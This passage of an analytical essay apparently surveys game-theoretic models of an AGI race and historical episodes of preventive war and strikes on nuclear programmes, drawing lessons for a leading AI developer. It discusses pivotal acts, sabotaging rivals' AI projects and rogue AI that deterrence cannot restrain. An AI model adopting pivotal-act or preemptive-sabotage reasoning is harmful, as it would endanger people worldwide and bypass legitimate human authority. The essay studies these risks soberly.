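As an invented example, let *V* = 5, *D* = 20, *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *S* = 0. The leader expects 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 and the follower expects −4, so deploying has a negative expected payoff but is still better than following. If the catastrophe is five times as bad, the payoffs are −17 and −20, and the leader is still ahead by 3. With *D* = 20, a state would rather lead than follow whenever the AGI is worth more than 1.25, but it breaks even only if the AGI is worth at least 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because increasing *D* raises the break-even value without changing the 1.25 threshold.

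Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back in a nuclear standoff normally survives, so it weighs the gamble of a first strike against a payoff of about zero. The more destructive a war would be, the more cautious the state becomes. In the AGI race, a state that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

The incentive to go first is stronger if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's a 70 per cent chance. The payoff from following drops to −6, and the gap between leading and following grows from 3 to 5. Tan calls the additional 2, which equals *D*(π_self − π_rival), the "saviour premium". It arises because the expected loss from catastrophe no longer cancels when the two chances differ. With these numbers the state would deploy even if its AGI had no value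 at all, since −5 is better than −6. This is very close to the reasoning behind a pivotal act, and it gives an actor that fears rogue AI more a stronger reason to go first. If both states believe their own AGI is more likely to be aligned, both will rush, which Tan connects with the unilateralist's curse.

The model relies heavily on the assumption that if a state waits, its rival deploys at that moment with the same chance of alignment. Tan does let that chance rise with time spent on safety research, but a state in the model decides whether to deploy by comparing the payoffs from deploying and waiting at a single moment, without putting a value on another year of research. He defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default. He also expects a "warning shot", a disaster that people survive, to do little to slow the race, because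 the winner would still take everything.

Tan proposes two remedies. A developer could put up a large deposit before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To match the social cost, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. Or the winner could share the prize. With the numbers above, the developers would be as cautious as society would want if the follower received about 44 per cent. But the commitment problem arises again here, because a state whose AGI made it dominant could break the treaty that required it to share, and its rival would know this in advance.

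### Races that states could agree to slow

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND allow both states to hold back together. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either state accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. A baseline state has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. The temptation to accelerate against a careful rival outweighs the shared cost if

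(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although both would prefer mutual restraint. If the inequality is reversed, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it, but mutual acceleration is stable too.

For example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, so that the left-hand side is 1.6. If its rival is careful, a state gets 6 by also being careful and 7.6 − *c* by accelerating, so it accelerates if *c* is 1 and holds back if *c* is 2. If its rival is accelerating, the state gets 4.4 − *c* by holding back and 6 − *c* by accelerating too, so it accelerates whatever the value of *c*. The shared catastrophe therefore cancels out, as in Tan's model, but only for a state that expects its rival to accelerate.

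*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already argued that superintelligence presents states with a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from the two beliefs that usually motivate a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. If both are true, it argues, racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology, so states that want to survive have good reason to cooperate. This conclusion depends on survival mattering more than victory, which corresponds to a large *c* in the RAND model.

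Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is then easier if careful development earns more from ordinary AI products in the meantime than acceleration would. The nearer AGI is, the larger these extra earnings have to be. With the numbers above and *c* = 1, they have to exceed about 0.07 per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 0.6 if the chance is 50 per cent. Threats to retaliate also work better when many rounds remain. An agreement that both states find easy to keep in the early years could therefore fail as AGI approaches, when the danger is greatest.

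*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, presents the most optimistic model. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. The model sets the benefit of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from losing control, *C*, on the same scale. An early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman capped *C* at 1, so the harm from a disaster could never exceed the benefit of winning. Roussel and colleagues remove this cap.

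Their equations give two thresholds for a race in which the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the better-equipped side is fairly sure to win. A mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state should pause even if its rival races. Many people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning a technological race is good, and on that view self-interest alone would end the race. The thresholds are lower if second place is worth something or if the result is harder to predict.

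However, a state that "pauses" in this model while an equal rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and it will then build it safely. Pausing therefore reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. This small reduction is the only reason *C* affects a state whose rival is racing. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, the risk would be 15 per cent either way, the catastrophe would cancel out of the state's comparison as in Tan's model, and no value of *C* would lead a state to pause alone. A mutual pause in the model also has a better outcome than a real moratorium would, because one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence.

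Roussel and colleagues suggest that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, citing open letters, polls and government action. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, for instance, 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and in October of that year President Biden signed an order requiring developers to share safety tests with the government. This is weak evidence about how a government would weigh extinction against defeat. People can worry about AI and still want their own country to win, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

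### A race in which states can attack

In all three of these models, a state can influence its rival only by changing its own pace. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND paper, the United States and China can also sabotage each other. In the simplest version, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both countries choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential risks, such as misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI, that build up over time.

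A state that can attack won't necessarily do so. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if each side can credibly threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, both will slow down. A project that a rival is sure to wreck isn't worth starting. This differs from Root's result because the payoffs are different. If sabotage is easy and useful whatever the other side does, states will use it. If it is risky but would badly harm the victim, they may prefer to keep it as a threat.

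An option to attack, which Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out, would matter a great deal in the case they call "Subversion". Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 per cent of races in which both sides took equal care. Its lead is large enough for it to pause. The laggard can then raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent by cutting corners, and will do so unless *C* is above about 3.9. The leader now has a careless rival, some time to spare and a lot to lose, which is nearly the situation in the first two premises of the argument about pivotal acts. If it could disable the laggard's project at little risk, it might do better by combining a pause with sabotage than by only pausing or by racing.

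### Why the models disagree

The authors broadly agree that AGI could bring great power and that losing control of it would harm everyone. They reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about a state that holds back.

| Model | What a state chooses | What happens if it holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | When to deploy | The rival deploys at once, just as dangerously | Both rush, however bad the catastrophe |
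| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated pace | The danger disappears if the rival holds back too | Both race, or either joint outcome is stable |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | It may still win, and win safely | A pause is stable if catastrophe is bad enough |
| Root | Cooperate or sabotage | The rival still gains by sabotage | Mutual sabotage, unless existential risks build up |

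Tan's result depends on whether states can leave AGI undeployed. If they can, and each gets 0 when neither deploys, a state that expects its rival to deploy still goes first, because it prefers −1 to −4. But a state that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back, because it prefers 0 to −1. The suicide region then becomes the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe, and also Schelling's problem of two sides that would each attack only out of fear. Tan would answer that states can't realistically expect a rival to hold back once a race has begun, but that is a claim about how governments behave, which algebra can't settle.

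All these models have two players, but the number of actors also matters. A third state that doesn't believe in the danger could deploy while the other two held back, and Tan's cancellation would then apply to both of them again. Companies matter too, because a government can hold back only if it can control the developers on its territory.

The models also have conflicting implications for openness. Abraham and colleagues want states to verify each other's pace, because a careful state will accelerate if it suspects that its rival is doing so. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. Tan thinks that both effects occur, at different times. If inspections show that the rival is years away, the leader has time to be careful, but if they show that the rival is about to succeed, the state that is behind may deploy whatever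 it has. Under the commitment problem, that state might attack instead, and accurate information would only confirm how little time it had left.

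## American debates on preventive war in the early atomic age

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. It could have used them, or threatened to use them, to stop other countries from getting their own. Its position is the closest historical parallel to that of a developer considering a pivotal act.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected early on that the country's atomic lead would last three or four years at most. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up.

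### The Baruch Plan

The American government first tried to prevent an arms race by agreement. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the delegates they had to "elect World Peace or World Destruction". Most of the proposal's technical ideas came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the main contributor to an American report published that March.

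Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that made explosive material. It would license and inspect safer uses. International ownership was meant to make cheating easier to recognise, because any uranium plant run by a country would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

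*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from the Australian foreign minister H. V. Evatt, lists the offences Baruch wanted punished, including possessing a bomb, separating material suitable for one, seizing the authority's property and running dangerous projects without a licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto penalties. Baruch wanted no veto over atomic violations, because a great power could otherwise build a bomb and block its own punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates privately called this part of his plan "unrealistic".

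Under the plan, the United States would give up its own bombs last. It offered to stop making them once a treaty had established adequate controls, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported at the time. It would then dispose of its existing bombs and share what it knew about making them, but the plan set no date for any of these steps.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith (1946), reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, with controls to come later. Each government was asking the other to give up its advantage first and trust a promise, which is another case of the commitment problem.

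On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, notes that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have faced penalties chosen by countries friendly to the United States. Foreign managers and inspectors would also have worked inside a country that Stalin kept closed. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adds that even after disarming, the United States would have been the only country that had ever built a bomb, so if the agreement had collapsed it would probably have won the race to build the next one.

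Better terms might not have changed the result. Stalin had started his own bomb programme in 1943, and Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. On 30 December the commission adopted a report that included the ban on vetoes, by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect.

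### Russell's ultimatum

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, thought that only a world government with overwhelming force could prevent an eventual nuclear war. The American atomic monopoly gave the West a few years to create one. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins 1994) traces how far Russell supported preventive war. On 1 September 1945 Russell wrote in a private letter that an American war on Russia within two years was the one thing that could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

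Seven weeks later he came closer to doing so. In the magazine *Cavalcade* on 20 October, he proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would be pressed to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified and a pretext easy to find. He also offered a milder alternative, a defensive alliance under American protection. On 3 December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a powerful alliance should invite Russia to join and threaten war if it refused. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

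His confidence faded in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan. In March he gave no opinion on whether a threat would work. In May he endorsed the policy in a letter to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, and added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

The best-known episode is Russell's talk at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. Answering a question, he said that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, the choice was between war before it had atomic bombs, war afterwards, and submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who heard the talk and later became Britain's finance minister, remembered it half a century later as a plain argument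 for an American nuclear attack.

Historians still disagree about what to call Russell's position. Perkins describes it as conditional preventive war, and finds only one statement, the Marseille letter, in which Russell recommended an ultimatum he expected to fail. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, responds that Russell advocated threatening war to avoid it, which is different from advocating war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thinks the ultimatum required the Soviets to give up so much sovereignty that the distinction nearly disappears.

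The record supports the conditional reading, but Russell was not bluffing. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had been prepared to go to war if the Soviets continued to refuse. Whether the threat was conditional matters more for judging Russell than for predicting what the Soviet Union would have done, since a government that receives such an ultimatum has to prepare for an attack whatever the sender hopes. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that open threats could also leave the Kremlin unable to yield even when yielding made sense. Blitz considers Russell's failure to address this argument a weakness.

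### Calls for war without an ultimatum

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, reportedly wanted to attack the Soviet Union without an ultimatum, which would have left it no way to avoid the attack. People often quote him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces the remark to an obituary in *Life* magazine in February 1957, so the wording is somebody's recollection, published after his death.

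Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, gave a speech at the Boston naval shipyard on 25 August 1950 that the Truman Library's *Matthews, Francis P. Papers* describe as a proposal for "preventive war". The Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb, and North Korea had invaded South Korea two months earlier. Gian Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) quotes Matthews as wanting Americans to accept "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". *What Are We Waiting For*, a guide to documents from the controversy, notes that he compared such a war to the American Revolution, whose leaders he called "aggressors for freedom".

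President Truman was furious. Within days he called preventive war the weapon of dictators, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950) reported. Matthews kept his post until the following year, when Truman nominated him as ambassador to Ireland, according to Time's *Off to Ireland*.

General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his job almost immediately after telling a reporter that, if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" (History News Network, *Quote of the Day*, 2006). He had earlier argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force counts as defence. A leader in AI could stretch self-defence in the same way to justify attacking a rival's training run.

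### Why the United States did not attack

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States didn't have enough bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported on the likely effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. Gentile writes that the committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but thought they might unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that the committee did not expect the attacks to defeat the Soviet Union, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, included this assumption in their next emergency war plan.

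Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The first American war plan, drafted in 1946, had Western forces withdraw from the continent. By 1948 planners hoped to retreat while fighting and hold the Soviets at the Rhine. A war to protect the West from a future Soviet bomb could therefore have begun with the loss of America's main allies.

American intelligence was also poor. Target planners relied on old maps and captured German photographs for much of the Soviet interior, and the 1949 test surprised the American government. To stop a bomb programme, attackers have to know where it is. Anderson may have been right about his five sites, but he could hardly have known whether there were others.

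By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. American officials had much more power to attack by then than before the Soviet test, when they could still have prevented it. A leader in AI might face the same mismatch in timing if, as Seth Herd expects, early AGI is too weak to stop every rival.

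In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester considers the case for preventive war and asks why the United States let its nuclear monopoly end. According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's main answer is moral. He thinks a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubts that such a war would have solved the problem for good.

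The Office of Net Assessment's report agrees that moral aversion was probably the most important reason, but it goes too far in claiming that the United States never seriously contemplated preventive war while it had the atomic monopoly. Gentile describes a board of scientists and officers that urged the government in December 1947 to rethink what counts as aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that fear of a shrinking nuclear advantage strongly influenced American strategy between 1949 and 1954, and that thinking about preventive war was more common in the government than people later remembered.

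Quester and Trachtenberg can both be largely right, because many officials discussed preventive war and no president chose it. But an attack would have killed enormous numbers of people and also looked likely to fail, so this case can't show whether moral objections alone would have stopped Truman if victory had looked quick and certain.

### Rejection as policy

The government set out its reasons for rejecting preventive war in *NSC-68*, a secret strategy paper that a team led by the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote between February and April 1950. In a passage that Blitz quotes, the team expected a surprise attack to be "morally corrosive" for Americans. It thought many people at home, and even more abroad, would doubt that the United States had really tried to find a peaceful settlement. That doubt would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war,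 and victory would bring the country little closer to winning the ideological conflict. The team also estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, but it did not rule out a preemptive attack.

In September 1953, his first year in office, President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum to his Secretary of State whether, in a long arms race, duty to future generations might oblige the government to consider starting a war at the best available moment. By August 1954 he was telling reporters that he wouldn't even listen seriously to anybody who proposed a preventive war. His administration's basic security policy, drafted at the end of that year, rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

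### How far the comparison with AI goes

The American atomic monopoly was a much stronger position than any current lead in AI. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, whereas the leading AI developers are weeks or months apart. Theft would also do more to close the gap in AI, because a stolen model already works. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium.

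Control over materials might work better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. After the war the United States tried to buy up the world's known uranium, partly in the hope that there was very little of it, but the Soviet Union found enough on its own territory and in Czechoslovakia. Advanced chips come from a few extremely complicated factories, so a country that can't buy them can't easily get them another way.

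Several of the states that a leader in AI would want to stop already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1946. The leader would be as safe from nuclear retaliation as Truman was only if its AI could also disable those weapons.

If an AI could disarm rivals without killing many people, the strongest moral objection of the 1940s would mostly no longer apply. Allies might still object to an unprovoked attack, and the leader in AI would still have to coexist with the defeated country afterwards. A bloodless weapon could also frighten rivals more than the atomic bomb did. Stalin could reasonably doubt that Americans would burn seventy cities to prevent a danger that lay years ahead, but a rival could much more easily believe that the leader might switch off its data centres. The restraint that kept peace in the 1940s came partly from how terrible the bomb was, so countries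 may not show the same restraint with a weapon that seems humane.

The analogy weakens further if the danger is loss of control. Perkins points out that when Russell weighed an early war, a later war and submission, he underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence. Coexistence was possible because Soviet leaders wanted to survive and could decide not to use their bombs. A rogue AI could act without anyone deciding to use it, and threatening its developer would not deter it. People who favour a pivotal act can therefore argue that Russell's reasoning fits AI better than it fitted the bomb.

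It is also unclear how wrong Russell was about the bomb. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the Soviet test would be 0.99^77, or about 46 per cent. The long peace is some evidence against his fears, but moderate luck could also explain it. It is stronger evidence against his prediction that, without a world government, war would come fairly soon.

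The risk of losing control makes agreement easier in one way, because nobody wants an AI that turns on its owner. Rivals therefore have a common interest in safety that had no close counterpart in 1946, when Stalin wanted a working bomb and the United States feared he would get one. But Baruch's order of events would be more dangerous with AI. American bombs would have sat in storage while the controls were being set up, whereas a leader in AI that kept developing its system until everyone else had submitted to inspection could lose control of it in the meantime.

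Unlike the United States in those years, a private company could not sign a treaty and would have no army to protect itself or its allies. But its decisions would face fewer checks. Matthews and Anderson had superiors who could disown or dismiss them, and the Joint Chiefs had to propose striking first to a president who answered to voters and allies. A few executives with a capable AI could make the same decision in a week, before anyone with the authority to overrule them had heard of the plan.

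## Attacks on weapons programmes, arms races and war

Truman let the American atomic monopoly end without a war. Other governments have bombed their rivals' reactors, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because Russia was about to become stronger. Political scientists have counted how often states attack early and how often arms races end in war, though their results depend heavily on what they count.

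### How often states strike first

Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, found only three preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argues that such wars are rare partly because a government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support. In October 1973, for example, Israeli leaders learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria would attack, but decided not to strike first, partly to keep American support.

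Preventive motives seem to be much more common. Between 19 and 33 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon count as either preventive or preemptive, depending on the coding rules. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that historians' accounts reveal preventive logic in many decisions to go to war. Definitions explain some of the difference, because governments usually have several reasons for fighting. A researcher who counts every war in which fear of decline played some part will find many more preventive wars than one who requires it to be the main reason.

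This suggests that a rival would be more likely to attack the leader in AI out of fear of being weaker later than out of fear of imminent sabotage. But the count of three preemptive wars in nearly two centuries doesn't show how likely a government is to attack when it firmly believes that an attack is coming. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often governments have held that belief, and nobody has a complete list of those occasions.

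### Arms races

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He measured how fast each side's military had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that the result would be high only if both militaries were growing quickly. For example, the product would be 100 if both grew by 10 per cent a year, but only 19 if one grew by 19 per cent and the other by 1 per cent. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

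Other researchers doubted these figures. Wallace's index could be high when only one side was building up, and he split each world war into many disputes between pairs of countries, so a few decisions in 1914 and 1939 could count as many confirmations of the theory. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found a much smaller difference, which could easily have been due to chance. Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a positive link in every combination, even when she left out the controversial pairs from the world wars.

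| Study | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states give figures close to Sample's. About 21 per cent of the confrontations that followed an arms race, meaning a build-up on both sides, led to a war with at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 8 per cent of the rest.

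Even this link may not mean that arms races cause wars, because states that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose that bitter rivals go to war in 25 per cent of their confrontations and other states in 5 per cent, whatever weapons they buy. If bitter rivals account for 80 per cent of the confrontations that follow a build-up and 15 per cent of the others, war will follow 21 per cent of confrontations after a build-up and 8 per cent of the others. These percentages match the newer data, although weapons have no effect in this example. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for tests that could tell whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious.

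All these studies also start from disputes, so they leave out arms races that never led to one, including any in which arming frightened rivals into avoiding a dispute. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of Sample's 53 disputes came from a separate arms race, and that another 100 races passed without a dispute. War would then have followed 14 of 153 races, or about 9 per cent. But the studies also leave out years without disputes between states that were not racing, so it isn't clear whether the full comparison would make arms races look safer or more dangerous.

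### Germany and Russia in 1914

Reiter counts the First World War among the few preemptive wars, but it may also have been preventive. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its army planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its troops. Russia was making this plan obsolete. It was building railways towards Germany with the help of French loans, and in the summer of 1914 it adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly two-fifths by 1917.

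Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and had better come soon. In the spring of 1914 he urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war. Moltke thought that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that he could not then cope with Germany's enemies. In the 1960s the historian Fritz Fischer used evidence of this kind to argue that the German government had deliberately chosen war.

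This evidence is stronger for the generals than for the civilians who made the final decisions. Jagow, who recorded Moltke's request only later, wrote that he had refused it. The meeting of December 1912 did not lead to war either. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, may have hoped that the other powers would tolerate a short Austrian war against Serbia, and accepted the risk of a larger war. Gerhard Ritter, Fischer's main opponent, thought that German leaders had acted defensively and misjudged the danger. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), divides responsibility among several governments, including those of France and Russia. Fear of Russia's growth could still have mattered on these accounts, because a government that expects to be weaker in 1917 will take more risks in 1914.

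Once the crisis began, military plans left little time for diplomacy. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, but its troops could have waited behind the border for weeks. The German plan required an attack on the Belgian city of Liège within days, so for Germany mobilising was almost the same as going to war. On 1 August the Kaiser heard, wrongly, that Britain might keep France neutral, and asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a change. The historian A. J. P. Taylor largely blamed the railway timetables for the war. Marc Trachtenberg thinks instead that the statesmen understood what mobilisation meant and ordered it after concluding that war was coming anyway.

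Trachtenberg's view is more plausible, since leaders still had to give the orders. But the timetables made waiting risky, and a state that planned to disable a rival's AI before the rival could respond would face similar pressure to act quickly in a crisis.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to AI projects than armies are, because the attacker usually wants to stop a technology rather than take territory. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to strike or consider striking if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. The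 coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error. In 2020 another team obtained the same result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

They found no sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation had held attackers back. That is surprising, because several governments gave these reasons for holding back. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant in the 1980s. India abandoned the plan at the last minute, and officials in New Delhi feared that "the international community would condemn us". In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor site. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war to stop it",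 but they held back partly because of the high military costs. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

The statistics and the case histories may both be right. The enemies a government fears most are often the ones best able to retaliate, so fear may encourage an attack as strongly as the risk of retaliation discourages it. A statistical test could then find that the risk of retaliation had no effect, even if everyone involved worried about it. The retaliation in these cases was also conventional, so the result can't show that governments would ignore a threat of nuclear retaliation.

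States have very rarely attacked nuclear programmes outside a war. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two such attacks since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Most attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers set back its production by a few months in 1943. Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. In 1991 American aircraft hit many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others that the United States did not know about.

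Across 16 attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2007, peacetime raids delayed the programmes modestly, and wartime raids delayed them less. The successful attackers struck long before a bomb was close, when their legal case was weakest. Anyone trying to stop a dangerous AI project would face the same choice between acting early, while sabotage is easy, and waiting until other countries can see the danger.

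These results probably overstate how well the next attack would work. Governments tend to attack only the programmes they think they can destroy. Potential targets also learn from earlier attacks and bury or scatter their facilities. The list of plans that governments considered and rejected is even less reliable, because many of the documents remain secret.

### Two decisions not to attack China

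In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb enough to consider force. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's officials discussed options including tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate in *Whether to “Strangle the Baby in the Cradle”* (2000/01). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

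Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. China could also rebuild, so an attack would only delay the bomb. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than start an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

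China had no nuclear weapons at the time, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation could not explain the American decision not to attack. The doubtful benefit of an attack and the political harm it would do were enough to rule it out. The Americans also turned out to be largely right about the consequences, because they coexisted with a nuclear-armed China and began to improve relations with it a few years later. Nobody could coexist with a rogue AI in the same way, because deterrence would not restrain it.

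Five years later the Soviet Union also considered an attack. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear facilities. American officials made clear that they would disapprove. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few weapons that could reach Soviet cities.

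Chinese leaders took the danger seriously. In September China's premier met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport, and in October the two countries opened border talks. Around the same time, China put its forces on alert and moved senior leaders out of the capital. The threat seems to have helped bring China to the negotiating table, but it didn't stop the nuclear programme. It also created a real danger that China would mistake some Soviet movement for an attack. Historians can't easily tell how much China's few bombs contributed to Soviet restraint, because fighting China's enormous army would have been a terrible prospect even without them.

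### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. Iran had damaged it slightly the year before. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France later refused to rebuild the reactor. The raid succeeded in the narrow sense that it destroyed its target without starting a war between Israel and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran.

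The attack on Osirak did much worse at keeping Iraq away from the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that it led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. A policy brief based on her research, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to make plutonium for bombs. Inspectors visited the reactor, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried to produce plutonium there. The secret programme had neither restraint, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

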